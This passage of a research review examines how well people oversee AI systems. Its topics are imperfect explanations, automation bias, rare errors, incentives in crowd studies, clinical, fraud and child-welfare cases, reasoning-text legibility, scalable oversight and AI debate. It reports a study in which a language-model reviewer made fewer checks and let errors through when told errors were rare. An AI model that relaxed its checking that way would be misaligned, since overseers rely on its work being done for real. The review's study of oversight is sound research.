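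In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) had 136 people identify bird species with help from an AI. Some of the AI's explanations did not fit the bird in the picture, even when the AI had named the right species. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially those who knew little about birds. Experts can accept a correct answer while ignoring a bad explanation for it, but novices may have no other basis for judging the answer.

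Incorrect explanations can also harm people's performance after they stop using the AI. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t be Fooled*, asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style. Some got correct advice with incorrect written explanations. They did worse with the AI, and also later when they classified buildings alone, apparently because they had learned the wrong reasons. A study that measures only whether people accept each answer would miss this, because someone who accepts a right answer for a bad reason is scored as correct and then applies that reason to the next building.

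Cabitza and colleagues (2024) combined accurate advice on logic puzzles with misleading explanations, and again found that the explanations influenced people's decisions. In *Can You Explain That?* (2019), players tried to identify a secret image by asking an AI questions about it. Separate online workers rated whether the AI's explanations were correct. Incorrect explanations made players much less successful, apparently because they stopped believing the AI's correct answers. Compared with no explanations, correct explanations helped players only in games where most of the AI's answers were wrong.

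### Obvious flaws that people ignore

Participants don't always react to a flaw that seems obvious to the researcher. Chu and colleagues asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photographs. Most groups saw the same model's predictions, but with different heatmaps. Some saw the model's real heatmaps, which mostly marked the eyes and the lines on the face. Others saw either heatmaps from a faulty model, which often marked the background as well, or random heatmaps that avoided the face entirely. Because these groups saw the same predictions, the quality of the heatmap was unrelated to whether the prediction was right.

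| What people saw | Average error (years) | "Reasonable" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and real heatmap | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and faulty model's heatmap | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The differences in error between the four groups with predictions were not statistically significant. Faulty heatmaps did not make people stray significantly further from the model's predictions either, although random ones could have moved their guesses by up to about a year and a half. Some participants noticed the problem. One wrote that the AI was bad at recognising faces but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This participant judged the prediction itself, which can be sensible when the prediction is easy to assess and the explanation is bad.

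The experiment shows that researchers can't assume a flaw will affect participants' decisions just because the researchers can see it. It doesn't show that people can't use a heatmap to detect errors, because these faulty heatmaps didn't indicate which predictions were wrong, so people could ignore them without making worse decisions.

Written explanations can have obvious flaws too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a language model. The model's answer was either right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once and never learned which answers were right, so feedback could not affect their trust. The table shows how often they agreed with the model.

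| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| **Wrong answers** | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

When people saw only the model's answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible. Adding an explanation made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when the model gave sources.

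Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so here too there was no confusing case of a right answer with a flawed explanation.

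People accepted 83% of the wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it contradicted itself. The contradictions seem to have helped, but most people still accepted the answer even though the evidence against it was on the screen. People who saw no explanation accepted about 73% of the wrong answers (calculated here). The contradictions may therefore have done little more than cancel out the persuasive effect of an explanation.

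Kim and colleagues did not add these contradictions deliberately, so the comparison depends on three questions that may have differed from the other nine in other ways. Researchers could better isolate the effect by writing two versions of each explanation, one with a contradiction and one without, and showing each participant one at random. Including explanations of both right and wrong answers would show whether contradictions help people judge the answer or just make them more sceptical.

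### The case for explanations that expose errors

One could object that explanations are meant to expose errors, so it seems odd to discount a result because the error was easy to see. If a heatmap highlighting the shoulder leads a clinician to reject a wrong diagnosis, it has served its purpose, and it may be what made the error easy to see.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people check the answer. Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, people have to trust the answer or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws its path, they can quickly see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On this view, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision, because even a path drawn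 after the fact is useful if people can check it.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five people with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. None of the other 24 results clearly showed an explanation producing such a gain. But Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed checking, and they did so after the experiments had been published. Also, four of the five successes involved answering questions and the fifth involved a maze, so the type of task could explain part of the pattern.

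The maze also has limits as a model for other decisions. A path that crosses a wall shows the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another way through. Fok and Weld call the equivalent case in other tasks "right for the wrong reason", and note that the person then has to solve the problem from scratch. They also think explanations rarely reveal an error clearly in most decision tasks, because an AI can be wrong for a credible reason.

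If they are right about this, a study in which three quarters of the errors are visible is unlike most real work. Visible errors are legitimate evidence when they resemble the errors an overseer will face. In a maze, every false path crosses a wall or stops short of the exit, so people who learn to check paths in an experiment can check them elsewhere. A heatmap can expose a faulty diagnosis if the AI relied on the patient's shoulder, but not if it relied on an old scar in the lung. A hospital would need to know how many of its AI's errors are of each kind.

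That share may also change. Developers will probably fix the most obvious errors first, and a hospital is unlikely to buy a system that keeps marking shoulders. The remaining errors would then be harder to see than those in a study of an early version, so the early results would make oversight look better than it is.

### Designing studies around visible errors

The most thorough remedy is to cross the two factors, so that right and wrong answers each come with both sound and flawed explanations. Researchers can edit real explanations, take them from another model as Chu and colleagues did, or build artificial cases like Baer's wavy lines. Each approach makes the explanations less realistic. Using random heatmaps, for example, doesn't test how people respond to the mistakes in real ones. Selecting cases from a larger pool, as in the X-ray study, keeps the explanations real, but some combinations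 may be so rare that researchers have to search many cases to find them.

Making wrong answers look like right ones removes clues that have nothing to do with the explanation. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check details that an AI had extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers edited these to match the right ones in format and level of detail, so nobody could reject an answer just because it looked vague.

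| Shown with the answer | Accepted overall | Errors caught (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three relevant passages | 64.7% | 81% |
| Explanation by a language model | 86.5% | 40% |

Even in this study, some errors were easier to see than the researchers had intended. They had asked the language model to justify every answer, but some of its explanations for wrong answers gave reasons why the answer was incorrect, and the researchers kept these explanations in the study. Participants presumably caught more of those errors, so they probably caught fewer than 40% of the wrong answers that came with a persuasive explanation.

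Participants find it harder to recognise a wrong answer from its content when they cannot solve the problem themselves, as in Palod's experiment, but they can still notice a mistake in the explanation.

Researchers can also measure how visible errors are before the experiment. One group of judges sees only the answers and marks those that look wrong. A second group also sees the explanations and marks any mistakes. The judges should know about as much as the participants and should not take part in the main study. The radiologists in the X-ray study rated whether explanations were correct, not whether participants could spot the flaws, and a medical student may miss a flaw that is obvious to a specialist.

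To keep earlier errors from affecting later decisions, researchers can withhold feedback, as Kim and Pafla did, and randomise the order of the cases. But real overseers often find out that the AI was wrong, for example when a patient comes back sicker. If that is part of the job, researchers can give feedback to a randomly chosen half of the participants and measure its effect. It also helps to look separately at the first wrong answer each person sees, before any visible errors have made them suspicious.

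Finally, studies should report results for each type of error. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) found that highlighting had no significant overall effect on how well people detected faults, but that it helped or hurt depending on whether the AI had judged the item correctly and put the highlight in the right place. Separate figures also let readers adjust the result to their own setting. If three in four of the AI's errors were visible in a study but only one in ten is visible at a hospital, the hospital can estimate its own detection rate from the published figures, provided its clinicians respond to each kind of error as the participants did.

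## From online volunteers to professionals and systems in use

A hospital can apply a study's detection rates to its own mix of errors only if its clinicians behave like the study's participants. Often those participants are crowd workers with only a small fee at stake, and the AI they work with is wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studies software developers who supervise AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and finds that research on oversight is disconnected from practice. Most of that research is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

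### What participants are paid for

Crowd workers take part mainly for the money, so the payment can affect how carefully they check an AI. Suppose a study pays 10 cents for each correct decision, the AI is right 75% of the time, and spending an extra minute on each explanation raises a worker's accuracy to 85%. That minute earns the worker one cent on average, or 60 cents an hour. They would earn more by accepting every answer and moving on to another paid task. The study would record overreliance caused by the payment, not the explanation.

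*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers, published up to November 2023, in which crowd workers made decisions with an AI. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, usually for accuracy, and eight did not mention pay. Researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb, and only 12 papers discussed how pay might have affected the results. A few experiments deliberately varied the payment. One found that rewards affected overreliance, while another found that higher stakes made no difference to trust within the small range it tested. The tasks and outcomes differed too much for these results to support a firm conclusion about the effects of pay.

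Kaur and colleagues advise researchers to decide which behaviour they want to encourage, then choose the base pay and bonus accordingly. Participants also have to understand the scheme, but only five of the 97 papers discussed this. In one study, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive a $2 bonus, then paid it to everyone.

A bigger bonus doesn't give a crowd worker a clinician's reasons for being careful or for hurrying. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier research in which accountability to other people reduced automation bias, while complex tasks and time pressure could increase overreliance. A clinician on a night shift faces all three, so real stakes don't guarantee more checking of the AI's advice.

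### How many people, and whom they represent

In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman examined 220 papers with user studies of explanations, published between 2012 and July 2022. They found that 88% gave no reason for their sample size and 68% drew conclusions about people or users in general. Only 14 of the papers were aimed purely at subject experts, such as clinicians or lawyers, while 152 were aimed purely at lay users.

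The 68% may overstate the problem, because a paper counted as generalising if it had a single sentence such as "people prefer" these explanations, even if the rest was more carefully worded. But 127 of the 150 papers that generalised gave no reason for their sample size. Among the quantitative papers, those with broader conclusions did not have clearly larger samples, except when Peters and Carman left out papers that had not been peer reviewed.

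Researchers can also use the term "lay user" loosely. In 107 of the 152 papers about lay users, Peters and Carman found no sign that the researchers had asked participants about their technical background, which can change how people respond to explanations.

In studies of oversight, the number of AI errors matters as much as the number of people. Suppose clinicians catch half of an AI's errors, and researchers want to test whether a heatmap raises that to 60%. By the usual statistical standards, they need about 390 AI errors in each group (calculated here, treating every decision as independent). Clinicians would have to read about 2,600 scans in total if the AI is wrong on 30% of them, and about 39,000 if it is wrong on 2%.

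### When errors are rare

Given those numbers, it makes sense that researchers use an AI that fails often. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the plates in Buçinca's food experiments, 30% of the scans in the chest X-ray study, and half of the problems in Palod's study. But people who encounter an error every few minutes have a reason to stay alert that most overseers don't.

Research on visual search suggests how much this could matter. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same pattern in trained radiologists and airport screeners. In cancer screening and baggage checks, real targets appear in well below 1% of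 cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

There are several possible reasons why people miss rare targets. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* names two: people want stronger evidence before they report a rare target, and they stop searching too soon. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches where 10% or 50% of trials had a target, and their title gives a third reason, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, a better heatmap may not help much, because a clinician who isn't paying attention won't take it in.

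These experiments study rare objects, which are not quite the same as rare AI errors. Pneumonia can be common on a ward where the AI almost never gets it wrong, so the errors that clinicians there are checking for are still rare. The clinicians also see the AI's answer, which people searching for a target usually don't have.

High error rates can also distort a study. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites research suggesting that automation can be worse than none if it is right less than about 70–75% of the time. Many laboratory AIs are near or below that level. It is sensible for a participant to be suspicious of such a system, but the same person might be less wary of an AI that is right 98% of the time.

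The closest test with AI agents is *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 people supervised agents that wrote code. Some of the code contained defects that produced no error message. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but often never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found the defects much more often on some tasks than on others. A visible failure could prompt them to look more closely again, but this extra attention did not always last. If it can fade within a single experiment, it may not last through months in which the agent rarely fails visibly.

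Radiologists can also miss AI errors that are fairly common. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Its 30% error rate was also much higher than a hospital would accept, which could have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work.

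Adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people classifying blood cells, points out that when positive cases are rare and all reviewers see few of them, the reviewers can develop the same bias and miss the same positive cases. To measure the effect on oversight directly, researchers would have to vary how often the AI fails, with and without explanations, over sessions long enough for people to settle into a routine.

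### Fraud analysts and realistic conditions

Two studies show how much a realistic design can change the result. The first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), had three professional fraud analysts review online purchases with a risk score from a model a retailer was already using. Half of the purchases were fraudulent. The analysts were faster but much less accurate with the score than with the purchase details alone. Adding explanations of the score recovered much of the lost accuracy.

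In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with the same three analysts and made it more like their job. Fraud made up 15% of the purchases, the real rate among those the model sends to human reviewers. Analysts could pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague instead of having to approve or decline it. They were also shown two placebo explanations, one listing random features of the purchase and the other listing useless ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

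They scored decisions by their cost to the retailer. A fraud that got through counted as a loss of three times the purchase price. A legitimate purchase that an analyst blocked counted as a loss of 0.8 times the price, because the customer might pay another way or never come back. The table shows the total as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in. The real explanations came from LIME and two methods for models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP) and TreeInterpreter.

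| Shown with the purchase | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 |
| Risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 |
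| Score and useless features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 |

None of the real explanations improved decisions compared with the score alone, and together they made the analysts significantly slower. The score saved time mainly because analysts escalated fewer purchases, and the researchers added ten minutes for each escalation. Accuracy is a poor measure here because approving every purchase would have been 85% accurate but caught no fraud.

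Analysts were sure of their decisions 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% of the time with LIME, but they escalated about as many purchases in both cases. They rated the placebo explanations much lower than the real ones, so they could tell that something was wrong with the placebos, but their decisions were about as good with either.

The explanations may still have done harm. Analysts' catch rate for fraud was about 10 percentage points lower with them than with the score alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but each row of the table includes only about 75 frauds, so the margin of error is roughly 16 points. Catch rates were just as low with the placebos, which suggests that the content of the explanations did not cause the drop, if the drop was real. The order could have contributed, because every analyst saw the purchases alone first, then the scores, then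 the explanations, and finally the placebos.

Each condition had 500 purchases, which gives a fair picture of these three analysts but little evidence about others. The second study also changed several things at once, and the analysts had more practice by then, so comparing it with the first can't show whether the fraud rate, the scoring or something else caused the different results. Amarasinghe and colleagues' conclusion that seemingly minor simplifications can lead to a recommendation that fails in real work is better supported.

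### Matching papers to reviewers

The fraud analysts had to take time from their normal work to participate. Chen and Talwalkar (2023) say in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that this experience led them to begin their next project with a proxy task. The proxy stood in for the real job of choosing reviewers for a scientific paper, with help from a model that scores how well each candidate's publications match the paper.

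*Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the proxy task, in which 271 crowd workers read a short summary and chose which of three news articles it came from. They had three minutes for each of 16 questions and saw the model's score for every article. In the four easy questions, the articles were about different subjects, and the right one always had the highest score. In the 12 hard questions, the articles covered similar events, and the right one had the highest score only a third of the time.

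| Highlighting in the articles | Correct on hard questions |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| SHAP: words that raised or lowered the score | 35.2% |
| Key sentences chosen by a summarising program | 36.7% |
| Passages closest in meaning to the summary | 58.6% |

SHAP made people significantly less accurate, yet most said the highlights were helpful. In one question about a volcano in Chile, only the correct article mentioned rising rivers, and SHAP did not clearly highlight that passage. Highlighting the text that influenced the model's output can easily miss passages a person needs to check.

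The successful highlighting compared the summary with each article. It did not explain the model and would have worked just as well without the score. The study is therefore good evidence for building tools around the task, but weaker evidence about choosing reviewers, because an editor knows the field, has to read longer documents, and rarely has a single right answer to find. Chen and Talwalkar sensibly treat the result on this proxy task as a reason to test the method in more realistic settings.

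### Clinicians shown a biased AI

The largest of these studies with professionals tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a faulty AI. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues published it in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

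Each clinician assessed two patients alone and six with an AI, and the researchers randomly chose who also saw heatmaps. The AI was a reasonably accurate model for three of the six patients and, for the other three, one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time, and the table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points.

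| | AI without heatmaps | AI with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard AI** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Biased AI** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When clinicians used the biased AI, adding heatmaps improved their performance by about two points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which could be due to chance. Even if the true benefit were at the top of that range, clinicians would still have done about four points worse with the biased AI and its heatmaps than with no AI.

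Some of the heatmaps highlighted low bone density, a sign of age that is irrelevant to pneumonia, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This was a warning that the model was relying on the patient's age, but clinicians had to recognise it as one. A clinician with expertise in lungs may still know very little about how image models go wrong. Jabbour similarly said that better tools are needed to tell clinicians why a model made a decision in a way they can understand.

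The random assignment and the number of clinicians make this study much stronger evidence than the fraud study about whether heatmaps help. But it was still a survey, and the clinicians weren't treating real patients. They saw the biased AI only three times, so the study can't show whether they would have learned to recognise its faults with more exposure.

More recent clinical research has not filled the gap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The one it considered most rigorous had 118 non-expert participants. In a second, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with an added heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians,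 who rated heatmaps highly for trust and clarity, but it did not measure their decisions.

Some clinical studies can't test whether people catch an AI's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) showed participants only correct advice, so an explanation that made them accept everything would have looked like a complete success.

### A fault in a child-welfare system

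Researchers can't ethically give wrong risk scores to people who are deciding whether a child is in danger, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault caused staff to see wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the county's records to find out how staff responded.

Staff on the county's hotline decide whether to investigate reports of possible neglect or abuse. From August 2016, a tool used government records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to be taken from home was high enough, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Some database searches wrongly returned zero, so the score on the screen was sometimes too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the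 decisions they had made.

Staff did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but their choices followed the risk scores more closely afterwards. But they did not rely on the scores alone. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Of the families investigated in that range, more than half of those whose scores were too low then received services, compared with 15% of the others.

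Staff were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. This difference is only modest evidence that they could tell which labels were wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff caught errors because they could still hear the caller and look up the family's records, which often contained the information that the tool had misread. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so new staff who had always worked with a score might do worse. A clinician who sees the whole scan and knows the patient's history has a similar chance to catch errors, unlike someone who sees only an AI's summary.

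The recalculated score is what the model would have predicted with the right inputs, not the child's true risk. Some inputs also changed as cases developed, so a few apparent errors may reflect facts that came to light later. The tool also gave no explanations. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs might have helped staff discover the fault or discouraged them from checking the original records, but their data can't show which.

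### What logs can and cannot show

The Allegheny study has strengths that are hard to match in a laboratory. The decisions mattered, the staff were doing their normal work, and nobody had told them to expect errors. Researchers can use logs from a system in use to measure how often people override it, how long they take to decide, and whether their habits change over months.

Logs rarely isolate the effect of an explanation, because organisations tend to give it to everyone at once. If a hospital adds heatmaps in March and clinicians override the AI more often in April, the heatmaps may be the cause, but the hospital may also have trained its staff, updated the model or admitted different patients. If the hospital lets clinicians choose whether to open the heatmap, they will probably open it for difficult scans, which could make heatmaps look harmful even if they help.

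Logs also tend to include the correct answer for only some cases. The county learned whether a family needed services only if it investigated the report. In a hospital, a scan may never get a second look if the clinician and the AI agree on it, so their shared mistakes aren't recorded as mistakes.

A hospital could avoid some of these problems by showing every AI diagnosis but adding the heatmap to a random half of the scans. Experts would then check a random sample from each half, including scans where the clinician had agreed with the AI. This might take tens of thousands of scans if errors are rare. A quicker method would be to plant known errors in the AI's live output and record whether reviewers catch them. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and someone would have to remove any that reviewers missed before they did harm. Planting many would also make errors more common,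 which might make reviewers more careful than usual.

### Simulated participants

Since professionals are expensive and errors are rare, some researchers use language models to simulate participants. This can improve a study before any people take part. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives a draft questionnaire to 50 simulated people and looks for differences in how they interpret it. In one draft, a question asked how often people had encountered AI-generated content online. Some simulated participants answered "rarely" because they doubted they could recognise it. The question mixed up how much of this content people saw with how much they could identify.

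The simulated answers don't have to be realistic for this purpose, because a question with two plausible readings needs rewriting whether a person or a simulation reveals the problem. Twelve researchers who tried the tool on their own studies found it useful, and some of the problems it flagged matched ones they had found separately in pilots with people.

Using simulated answers as data is much riskier. Hazra and colleagues cite evidence that simulated opinions lean towards certain groups, that simulated people can become caricatures, and that the spread of opinion can be wrong even when the average looks plausible. An error in the spread would also mislead a researcher who used simulations to choose a sample size. In one earlier experiment, different language models produced different patterns of answers from the same descriptions of people.

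*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how easily a simulation could be mistaken for evidence about human vigilance. A language model reviewed AI-written drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When the prompt gave the true rate, no errors got through. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the model made about seven fewer checks per draft and let errors through in 22.5% of cases. This resembles a person relaxing because errors are supposedly rare, but the prompt also stated the cost of a check and of a missed error, so the model could have worked out that checking was not worthwhile. The test also did not involve a long shift or wandering attention. The paper says that the test shows nothing directly about people.

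Chen and colleagues screen explanations with machine-learning models, which are a more limited kind of simulation. Chen and Talwalkar report that when researchers applied these models to the fraud task, the results agreed with the finding that analysts didn't benefit from explanations. Like the ideal reasoner of Guo and colleagues, these models aren't designed to imitate how people decide.

Before using simulated participants as evidence of human behaviour, researchers would have to show that these participants respond to a given change the same way people do. For oversight, the simulated participants would have to match how often people accept right and wrong answers, with and without the explanation, on new cases that the language model could not have read about in training. Matching crowd workers would not be enough to support a claim about radiologists.

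## Testing oversight of language models with known faults

Someone who oversees a language model often has little evidence besides the model's own account of its work, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI's diagnosis can look at the scan. The model's account usually reads well whether or not the answer is right, and it may leave out what caused the output. The overseer may also lack the expertise to judge the work, as when a manager without legal training has to approve a contract analysis. Researchers who study this kind of oversight therefore need to know the truth without relying on their participants, so they have used questions that experts have already answered and models with deliberately planted faults.

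Even people who are used to reading models' reasoning text find it hard to check. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users said the text was long and repetitive, and that they lost track of which premise supported which conclusion when the model corrected itself. They checked steps by searching the web or relying on what they already knew. The team then built a tool that marks suspect steps, but the user evidence for it comes from interviews with 16 people, so it is mostly self-report.

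### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences in a reasoning text influenced a later one. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solved 15 school arithmetic problems. The researchers picked a target sentence from the reasoning text, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target sentence again, with random variation turned off so that the deletion was the only difference. If the target sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as influential. Another language model compared the meanings, and the researchers left out borderline cases.

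Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. In each, they saw the reasoning text up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, and had to choose the only influential one. As a hint, they also saw how the target sentence would have begun after the deletion.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best scored 48%. People who took longer did no better, nor did those with a scientific background or more experience of AI. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right on only about 40% of those questions.

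Some of the wrong choices were sensible. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence said that if Seattle had 20, Charleston would have 4 times 20. Most people chose an earlier sentence, which said that Charleston had four times as many sheep as Seattle. That was arguably the right information, but deleting the sentence made no difference, probably because the model had repeated the same fact just before the target sentence.

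In another problem, the model worked out a total and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" The influential sentence was the first one, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model stated the total instead of questioning it. This supports the researchers' view that models use language in ways people wouldn't expect. But an overseer who wants to know whether the total is correct doesn't need to know why the model questioned it.

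The task was easier than real reading in some ways, because a real reader gets no hint and no guarantee that exactly one of four sentences matters. It was harder in others, partly because the answer could never be the sentence directly before the target, which is often the one a reader would most naturally connect with it. If the researchers had deleted that sentence, the model would have written it again. The arithmetic was also so easy that the models solved every problem and may not have needed most of what they wrote. People might follow the connections better on a harder problem, where later steps depend on results that appear only in the text.

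Participants scored 38% on the text from DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on the text from Qwen3. This doesn't establish that DeepSeek-R1's text is easier to follow, because each score comes from only about 25 questions and the analysis didn't account for differences in question difficulty.

The experiment is good evidence that people can't tell just by reading how a model got from one sentence to the next, even when many readers agree. That matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a model relied on something it shouldn't have. The experiment is much weaker evidence on whether people can catch wrong answers, because someone can spot a multiplication error without knowing which sentence influenced which.

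*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) comes closer to that question because its participants read reasoning text with known errors. People who flagged an error reported much less trust in the model and agreed with it less. People who missed the error showed levels of trust and agreement close to those for text without errors. Omissions were the hardest errors to detect, presumably because there was no incorrect text to notice.

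### Judging answers that people cannot produce

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI that knows more than its overseers. Researchers study it by giving non-experts questions that experts have already answered, because they couldn't score answers to questions that nobody can answer. The gap between participants and experts stands in for the gap between people and a more capable AI.

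*Confirmation bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reports two experiments of this kind. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, drawn from medicine, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. They gave their best guess, chatted with a language model, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got three of each person's four right. People were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers.

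Before the chat, half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers. This had no detectable effect on overall accuracy, but these participants did clearly better on the questions the model got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer, with no clear difference by whether it was right or wrong. That looks like a change in acceptance bias, though their accuracy when the model was right did not fall noticeably.

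The conversations make it hard to count how many errors people caught. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. But in 20 of these, the model had supported the right answer during the chat, so there was no error left to catch. The researchers found only 40 cases in which participants had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the answer from what the model told them. People caught 38% of the errors if all 72 cases count, or 21% if only these 40 do (calculated here).

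The second experiment avoided this problem by showing everyone the same written answers, 75% of which were right. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answers also scored 73%.

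Participants were more confident in the AI's answers after their research than before, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits an existing belief. This is plausible because participants knew the AI was usually right and had seen its answer before they started searching. But a difficult question can also lead an unbiased person to misleading pages. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to randomly assign people to see the AI's answer before or after their research. The ten people without AI answers are too few for that comparison.

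If the researchers are right, the order matters a great deal for oversight. People usually check an output after seeing it, so a study that hides which answer the AI favours may make oversight look easier than it is.

The same paper reanalyses an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model, though they may have talked longer about harder questions. Much of the gain could have come from people answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. This doesn't require them to recognise any of its errors, and it works only as long as they know things the model doesn't.

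### Debate between two AIs

In a debate, two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which answer is right. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. They often compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer. They assign this answer so that it is right about half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptics. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each participant to judge only one case, about a little-known scientific or technical development. Both teams recorded people's answers before and after the AI's arguments.

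| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| **COVID-19 claims** | | |
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| **Scientific and technical developments** | | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
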